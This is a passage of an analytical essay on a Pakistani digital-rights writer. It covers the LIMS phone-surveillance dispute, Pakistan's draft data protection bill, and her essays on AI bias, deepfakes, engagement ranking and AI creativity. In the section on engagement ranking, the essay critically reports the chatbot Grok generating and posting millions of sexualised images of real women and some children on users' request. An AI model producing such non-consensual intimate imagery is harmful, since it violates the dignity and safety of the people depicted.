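Amnesty has good evidence about the suppliers. Its researchers traced the LIMS equipment through commercial trade databases and the Chinese firewall through leaked files from Geedge. Datafusion told Amnesty that it does not make LIMS, according to The New Arab's *Pakistan spying on millions through phone-tapping, firewall, Amnesty says*. This is consistent with Amnesty's account that Utimaco made the interception system and Datafusion made the monitoring centre where agencies read the results. Trade records show much less about how often the agencies use the equipment,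 or against whom. For that, Amnesty relied partly on interviews, including one with a journalist who said that officials questioned people he had phoned after he published a story on corruption.

The mistake only slightly weakens Kamran's argument about privacy, since LIMS can do most of what she feared. According to Amnesty, however, when someone visits a website over an encrypted connection, the operator can see which site it is but not the content. Most websites now use such connections, so people's ordinary calls and text messages are more exposed than their browsing.

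The mistake matters more for campaigners trying to stop the sales, because pressure on Canada would not affect equipment from Germany and the United Arab Emirates. Amnesty International has asked governments to review the export licences they issued. The German government refused to answer questions in parliament about licences for Utimaco and Datafusion, according to Amnesty's *Shadows of control*.

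### The government's case and the courts

Kamran's essay opens with an adviser to the prime minister defending the order on live television by saying that people with nothing to hide have nothing to fear. The government made a more serious case to the Supreme Court in August 2024, arguing that the High Court's restrictions had hindered the agencies in investigating crime, monitoring terrorism and carrying out counter-intelligence. It also argued that Sattar had gone beyond the dispute before him, because the parliamentary committee that Saqib had challenged no longer existed. It added that PECA already made unauthorised interception a crime.

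Pakistan had more terrorist incidents than any other country in 2023, according to The Diplomat's *Pakistan Expands Surveillance Powers Yet Again in the Name of ‘National Security’*. The article presents this as a sign that decades of surveillance have failed, but the figure cannot show whether that is true, since nobody knows how many attacks interception prevented.

Kamran concentrates on how officials use the language of security and, as in her report on the shutdown in FATA, does not ask whether the measure works. The military's chief spokesman had recently described criticism of the state as "digital terrorism", an offence that does not exist in Pakistani law. Kamran considers this an insult to people who lived through real terrorism, and warns that it turns investigative reporting or a protest into a security matter.

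The High Court's orders provide a more direct answer to the government, because Sattar had left the agencies free to intercept communications with a warrant under the 2013 Act, which Parliament passed for terrorism cases. If the work was urgent, the agencies could have asked for warrants, but they never had. The Islamabad police did have a valid complaint, because phone companies had stopped giving them data for criminal investigations. In his June order, Sattar told the companies to resume.

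On 19 August 2024 the Supreme Court suspended that order, which let the agencies use LIMS again, and barred the High Court from taking the case further. One of the two judges, Naeem Akhtar Afghan, complained at the hearing that nobody in the country wanted to uncover the truth. He was not on the five-member bench that later took over the appeal. Qazi found no further progress by July 2025, when challenges to the ISI order were also pending in the high courts of Lahore, Islamabad and Sindh. No later source reports a ruling.

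A comparison with South Korea suggests that much depends on judges. Dawn's *The age of surveillance* reports that South Korea's intelligence agencies also have broad powers under a 1980s law, but that the courts no longer let them use those powers for intrusive surveillance of civilians, and that officials who did so have been convicted of crimes.

### The Personal Data Protection Bill

In December 2024 the UN Human Rights Committee expressed concern about the ISI order and LIMS, and told Pakistan to adopt a comprehensive data protection law. The information technology ministry circulated a new draft bill soon afterwards. Kamran had helped write DRF's response to a version of the bill in 2018, and she analysed the new draft for GenderIT in *Between Privacy and Power* (2025).

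She credits the bill with several improvements. It adds caste and ethnicity to the definition of sensitive data and requires companies to verify children's ages and get their parents' consent. People could withdraw their consent, move their data to another service and have it erased, including by third parties that had received it. They could also challenge a decision made by a computer and ask for a human to intervene.

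Kamran doubts the consent rules would have much effect in practice. Facebook or Instagram can tell users to accept all its terms or leave, and an employee can hardly refuse an employer. Under the bill, organisations should not keep data longer than they need it, which conflicts with PECA's one-year retention rule. The bill covers automated decisions but has no clear rules on using personal data in AI systems.

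She objects mainly to section 34(2), which exempts state agencies on grounds of national security. The state is one of the largest holders of personal data in Pakistan. NADRA, the identity database whose breaches she had raised in 2018, covers about 220 million people, and a 2021 breach at the federal tax authority exposed the records of millions of taxpayers. The commission that would enforce the law would operate under the federal government, so Kamran expects it to pursue critics and spare institutions close to the state. She also opposes the pressure on companies to store data inside Pakistan. LIMS already gives officials access to communications in transit, and local storage would make it easier for them to obtain the records companies keep.

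She compares the bill unfavourably with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which she says imposes equal obligations on public and private bodies. This oversimplifies the GDPR, which applies to most public bodies but not to national security or to data that the authorities use in criminal cases, which a separate directive governs. An exemption for security work is therefore not unusual. Pakistan is different because neither a data protection law nor, under section 54, a judge would restrain the agencies. Kamran also writes that the bill "directly violates" GDPR principles, although these do not bind Pakistan and can serve only as a benchmark.

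The bill had not become law by March 2026, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers. No later source reports its passage, so in late 2026 Pakistan still appears to have no general data protection law and no authority to investigate breaches. The guide describes the 2023 draft and does not mention the 2025 text that Kamran analysed. The 2023 draft also required the future commission to devise a way of sharing sensitive personal data with the government on grounds of public order or national security.

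## Her essays on artificial intelligence

Between mid-2025 and April 2026, Kamran published four essays on artificial intelligence. In the first, she asks whether feminist AI (AI built and governed around justice, consent and the needs of those it harms) is possible, and doubts that it is.

### Bias and the case for refusal

The first essay appeared on GenderIT, and APC reposted it on 23 June 2025 as *Resisting extraction and centring justice in feminist futures for AI*. Kamran starts from research on biased systems. The computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found in *Gender Shades* that facial analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Safiya Umoja Noble described in *Algorithms of Oppression* how search engines reproduce racism and sexism, especially against Black women.

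Kamran follows Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian cognitive scientist, who traces biased AI results to societies that value efficiency and control over care and justice. If Birhane is right, better training data won't remove the cause of the bias. Kamran therefore writes that efforts to "fix" bias "merely sustain the status quo" unless the conditions in which people design and govern AI also change. She similarly distrusts corporate ethics boards because they can advise a company but cannot stop it.

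She sometimes uses sources loosely. She cites *Emotional Entanglement*, a report by the free expression group Article 19, as evidence about China's social credit system, although in her own reading list she describes it as a report on emotion recognition.

She makes eight demands of a feminist approach to AI:

- Examine how AI affects different communities, and challenge the idea that it is neutral or inevitable.
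- Reject uses that violate fundamental rights, including surveillance, profiling and predictive policing.
- Insist on meaningful consent to the use of personal and community data.
- Govern AI collectively, with shared ownership and clear accountability.
- Help people resist automation when nobody has assessed its effect on them.
- Support research led by marginalised groups and by communities in the Global South.
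- Treat environmental damage and exploited labour in AI production as feminist and human rights issues.
- Make room for other ideas of AI, based on care and not on profit.

Kamran bases her demand about research on the work of Sasha Costanza-Chock, a design scholar who argues that the people a design affects know things about it that outsiders rarely think of. She also draws on Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology*, which warns that apparently neutral systems can deepen inequality when their makers overlook it. She concludes that nobody can deal with gender bias separately from race, class, caste or disability.

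Kamran also argues that some AI is beyond reform, and that refusing to develop or deploy it "may be the most feminist response". She gives examples but no test for deciding which systems qualify. Police in Pakistan already use some that might. In *Emerging Technologies in Pakistan*, a policy paper for DRF, Shmyla Khan (2025) reports that Punjab's police use AI to forecast where crime will happen. In October 2025 the Karachi police announced their first arrest through facial recognition.

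The best argument for trying to reduce bias is that it has worked. In 2019 Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji retested the products covered by *Gender Shades* and found that all three companies had cut their errors, most of all for darker-skinned women. Kamran cites Buolamwini and Raji together for exposing how companies suppress critical research, but does not mention this result. If a fairer system detects a patient's skin cancer, the patient is better off even if the same company still owns the system. Kamran's argument is stronger where the use itself is harmful, as when police cameras that recognise darker-skinned women more accurately also make them easier to track.

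Other feminists are more hopeful about AI. *Redesigning the Algorithm* (Carver, 2026) presents the work of Nagla Rizk, a professor at the American University in Cairo who wants to build feminist AI through inclusion. According to the introduction to a GenderIT edition on the Middle East and North Africa, opposing technological development is never "particularly useful". Kamran's position is narrower than general opposition, because she wants to refuse certain systems and leaves open whether to engage with the rest.

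### Deepfakes and Pakistan's AI policy

Kamran applied the argument to Pakistan in *AI, Platform Profiteering Through Hate, and the Feminist Reckoning Pakistan Urgently Needs*, which DRF published in 2025. The essay is probably from the June edition of DRF's magazine Digital 50.50. Seerat Khan (2025) introduced that edition, which was on hate speech, in *Platform Accountability & Countering Hate Speech*.

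She begins with the 2024 general election. A fake video appeared to show Basharat Raja, a politician from Imran Khan's party, the PTI, announcing a boycott of the vote. In December 2023 the party itself had circulated an AI-generated speech in Khan's voice, because he was in prison. Kamran treats both as signs of a dangerous new politics, but the Raja video was meant to mislead voters, while the Khan clip let a jailed politician reach his supporters. Someone who campaigns against censorship might be expected to welcome the Khan clip, provided listeners knew how the party had made it.

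Her main concern is the intimate deepfake, a realistic fake sexual image or video of a real person. Abusers can now make one from a single photograph, and she writes that in Pakistan "family honour precedes lives". She says that one website, Mr. Deepfakes, hosted millions of such images before it closed, but that figure is doubtful. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that researchers counted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people on the site at its peak in 2023.

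Figures from DRF's helpline do not show how fast the problem is growing in Pakistan. ProPakistani's *Pakistan’s Online Harassment Problem Is Getting Worse* (2026) reports a rise from 2,029 cases in 2024 to 3,012 in 2025. The two numbers add up exactly to the helpline's total for May 2024 to December 2025, so the first apparently covers only eight months. If so, the helpline took about 250 cases a month in both years. The cases include every kind of online abuse, so deepfakes could have increased even if the total held steady.

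Kamran blames the law as well as the technology. PECA predates generative AI, and she argues that its ban on false information can be used against women who report abuse. She also writes that PECA offers no protection from AI-enabled harm. This criticism is less fair, because Section 21 already makes it a crime to publish a sexually explicit image with someone else's face superimposed on it. That wording may not cover a picture that puts a woman in a bikini, but enforcement looks like the bigger problem. UN Pakistan's *Pakistan’s National Strategy to Counter Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence* reports 135,000 cybercrime complaints in one year, of which 826 led to prosecution.

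The strategy in that title is Pakistan's first on the subject. The human rights ministry launched it with the United Nations Development Programme on 5 March 2026, according to UNDP (2026). In *DRF Comments on the National Strategy* (2026), Kamran's former employer called it timely, given the spread of deepfakes. Salwa Rana, a Pakistani lawyer by training, objected on GenderIT that the strategy relies on state institutions that have long failed women.

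Kamran also criticised the draft National AI Policy for serving companies and the state before users. Her criticism largely holds for the final version, the National Artificial Intelligence Policy 2025. According to Shmyla Khan, it creates a national AI fund, centres of excellence and training schemes, but relies on ethical principles rather than binding rules for protection. It also leaves out the workers who build AI, another of Kamran's concerns. She points out that companies outsource the filtering of violent and hateful material to underpaid people in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines.

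Kamran repeats an estimate that a 100-word answer from GPT-4 consumes more than 500 millilitres of water. In August 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.26 millilitres, nearly 2,000 times less. Google was measuring its own product and left out the water that power stations use, but this could hardly explain so large a gap. Kamran multiplies her figure by millions of users, so her total is far too high. Data centres can still strain the water supply in a dry region, which is a better reason for concern than the water used by a single answer.

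She ends the DRF essay by saying that it is "not a call for better AI". This is in some tension with the GenderIT essay, in which she asks for research led by marginalised communities and for spaces to imagine AI based on care, since any AI that resulted would presumably be better AI. The two essays are consistent if she means that improving today's commercial systems is not enough. She also writes in the DRF essay that AI's direction can change, but that nobody can build feminist technology without dismantling the infrastructure that allows violence and exploitation.

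A community that wants to train its own model needs chips and data centres, and a few large companies control most of them. Kamran does not explain how such a community could manage while that remains the case.

She has kept working on how governments regulate AI. She gave feedback on APC's (2026) study of AI and gender-based violence. In 2026 GenderIT listed a publication under her name about the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its summary matches the wording of AUDRi's *Feminist Guiding Principles and Commitments for Global AI Governance* (2026), a coalition text that asks governments to put gender equality at the centre of AI rules, so she may have posted the text without writing it.

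Kamran says little about what poorer countries could gain from AI. Where doctors and teachers are scarce, the alternative to an imperfect AI system may be no service at all, and rejecting AI would most hurt the people she wants to protect. The African Observatory on Responsible AI, in a submission to the same UN process, sees "immense potential" in AI if people guide it well. Shmyla Khan held 11 focus groups with a total of 79 journalists, students and media workers, and participants also hoped for better accessibility and more efficient newsrooms.

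One student in Islamabad told Kamran that people in a developing country "do not have the luxury" of judging whether AI is good or bad, because they will fall behind if they don't use it. This is an argument for adopting AI, but it also supports her complaint that people in countries like hers have no real choice.

### How engagement-based ranking rewards abuse

*Privacy, Profit, and the Infrastructure of Online Gendered Violence* (March 2026), also written for DRF, is Kamran's fullest explanation of why abuse spreads. She argues that technology-facilitated gender-based violence starts with personal data, such as leaked phone numbers or photographs copied from a profile. Platforms then spread the abuse through engagement-based ranking, which shows people the posts most likely to make them react.

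The software counts a click, a share or a reply as a sign of interest, whether the user is pleased or furious. If a humiliating picture of a woman draws hundreds of angry comments, the platform shows it to more people, who add more comments. The platform sells advertising throughout, so it has little financial reason to intervene. As evidence, Kamran cites internal Facebook research that attributed 64 per cent of instances of users joining extremist groups to the company's recommendation tools.

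She says she made the same argument about revenue in an analysis for the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, which researches extremism and online harm. No other record of the analysis is known, and she gives neither its title nor its date.

The theory fits public harassment well, but it explains much less about blackmail, which she lists among the helpline's regular complaints. A man can threaten to send a woman's pictures to her father with a phone number and a messaging app, without a ranking system promoting anything. Kamran also acknowledges that several large advertisers have left X or cut their spending there. This complicates the argument, because abusive content can also cost a platform money.

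Her main example is Grok, the chatbot on X. Interest in its image editing rose sharply on 31 December 2025, after Elon Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Users then asked the bot to undress women and children in real photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Conger and colleagues at the New York Times estimated the scale of this, as did the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

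| | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images Grok posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images analysed | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| What they counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated number | 1.8 million | 3 million |

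Kamran misreads the second estimate and so understates the abuse. She writes that Grok produced about 3 million images and that 65 per cent of the sample was sexualised, which would make about 2 million sexualised images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the centre's breakdown, in which all 3 million images are sexualised.

The centre counted swimwear and underwear as sexualised, so its category is broader than pictures made without consent. It also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because that estimate rests on so few images, the true number could be anywhere between roughly 19,000 and 28,000 from sampling error alone.

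Kamran's account of X's response is incomplete. She criticises the company for limiting the feature to paying users and blocking it where local law required. X restricted image creation to subscribers on 8 January, but a week later it said nobody could use Grok's X account to put real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the bot then did not respond to most requests for bikinis, though it still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The separate Grok app and website kept making sexual images in private, so Kamran was right that X had not put safety first.

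The episode supports her point about profit better than her point about ranking. The estimates show how many images Grok posted, but not how often X's software recommended them. X's head of product did announce record engagement in early January, but he didn't mention the images. In November 2026 Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns Grok's developer. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the states allege the company deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users. If they prove this, they will have linked profit to abuse more directly than Kamran could.

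### "Don't ask AI, ask a peer"

The fourth essay belongs to a series that Kamran helped edit. In 2025 APC and GenderIT drew up a policy on AI-generated writing, in consultation with Global Voices, which had just released its own. The editors decided against a ban. They then paid writers and illustrators from different countries to answer two questions of the kind people put to a chatbot: why human creativity matters in the age of AI, and what a human rights approach to AI would involve. The series editorial, *Don't ask AI, ask a peer* (2026), which Kamran wrote with Ameya Nagarajan and Débora Prado, acknowledges that AI helps disabled people and authors who write in a second language, a concession Kamran does not make in her own essay.

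*For AI to work for us, it will have to stop* (2026) is about whether AI can replace people. She writes that "intelligent" content is often "just a more efficient way of repeating what already exists". Models learn from data full of racism and sexism and repeat those prejudices with an air of authority. They can imitate a caring tone, but they cannot care for anyone, live through anything or take responsibility for another person.

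Kamran's remark about repetition soon became dated. In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical theorems that no human had proved, and a new proof does not repeat what already exists. But she wrote "often", and much chatbot text is derivative, so these results refute only a general claim that AI cannot produce anything new. They do not affect what she says about care, because a system that proves a theorem still has no relationship with the people who use it, and nobody can hold it responsible for a wrong medical decision.

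Kamran dismisses talk of "conscious" AI as a new label for complex prediction. Many philosophers would say this is too quick, because knowing that a model predicts words doesn't settle what happens inside it as it does so. If consciousness depends on how a system processes information and not on what it is made of, a machine could in principle have it. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues started from that assumption in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They judged that no system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but found no obvious technical barrier to building one. Kamran does not address this argument. She could accept it and still object to replacing nurses or judges with software, because a conscious machine would not necessarily be caring or accountable.

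Another contributor disagrees with the premise of the series. Kira (2026), in *On centring the human*, argues that powerful groups have long defined "the human" to exclude people whose bodies or genders they consider unnatural. Kira, an artist, opposes refusing AI outright and recommends small datasets that people contribute by consent, with models designed for particular communities. This is more concrete than anything Kamran proposes about community-led AI, though Kira is not replying to her. The two essays are closer than their titles suggest, since Kamran wants a future built around all living beings, including plants and animals.

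She ends by saying that accountability should sit "where power does". She objects to making users responsible for AI's effects because they have no say in how companies build it. She wants people to ask, before a technology goes on sale, who made it and who benefits. But she also writes that "no government or tech company is coming" to defend people's rights, so it is unclear who would enforce the stronger regulation she had called for in 2025.

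The response to Grok suggests that she is too pessimistic about governments in general. Ofcom (2026), the British online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and within three days X said it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people. The European Union's ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced the ones it had.

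X said its January restriction applied to everyone, so women in Pakistan probably benefited from pressure by foreign regulators. But they had no influence over those regulators, and their own government still has no binding rules for AI.
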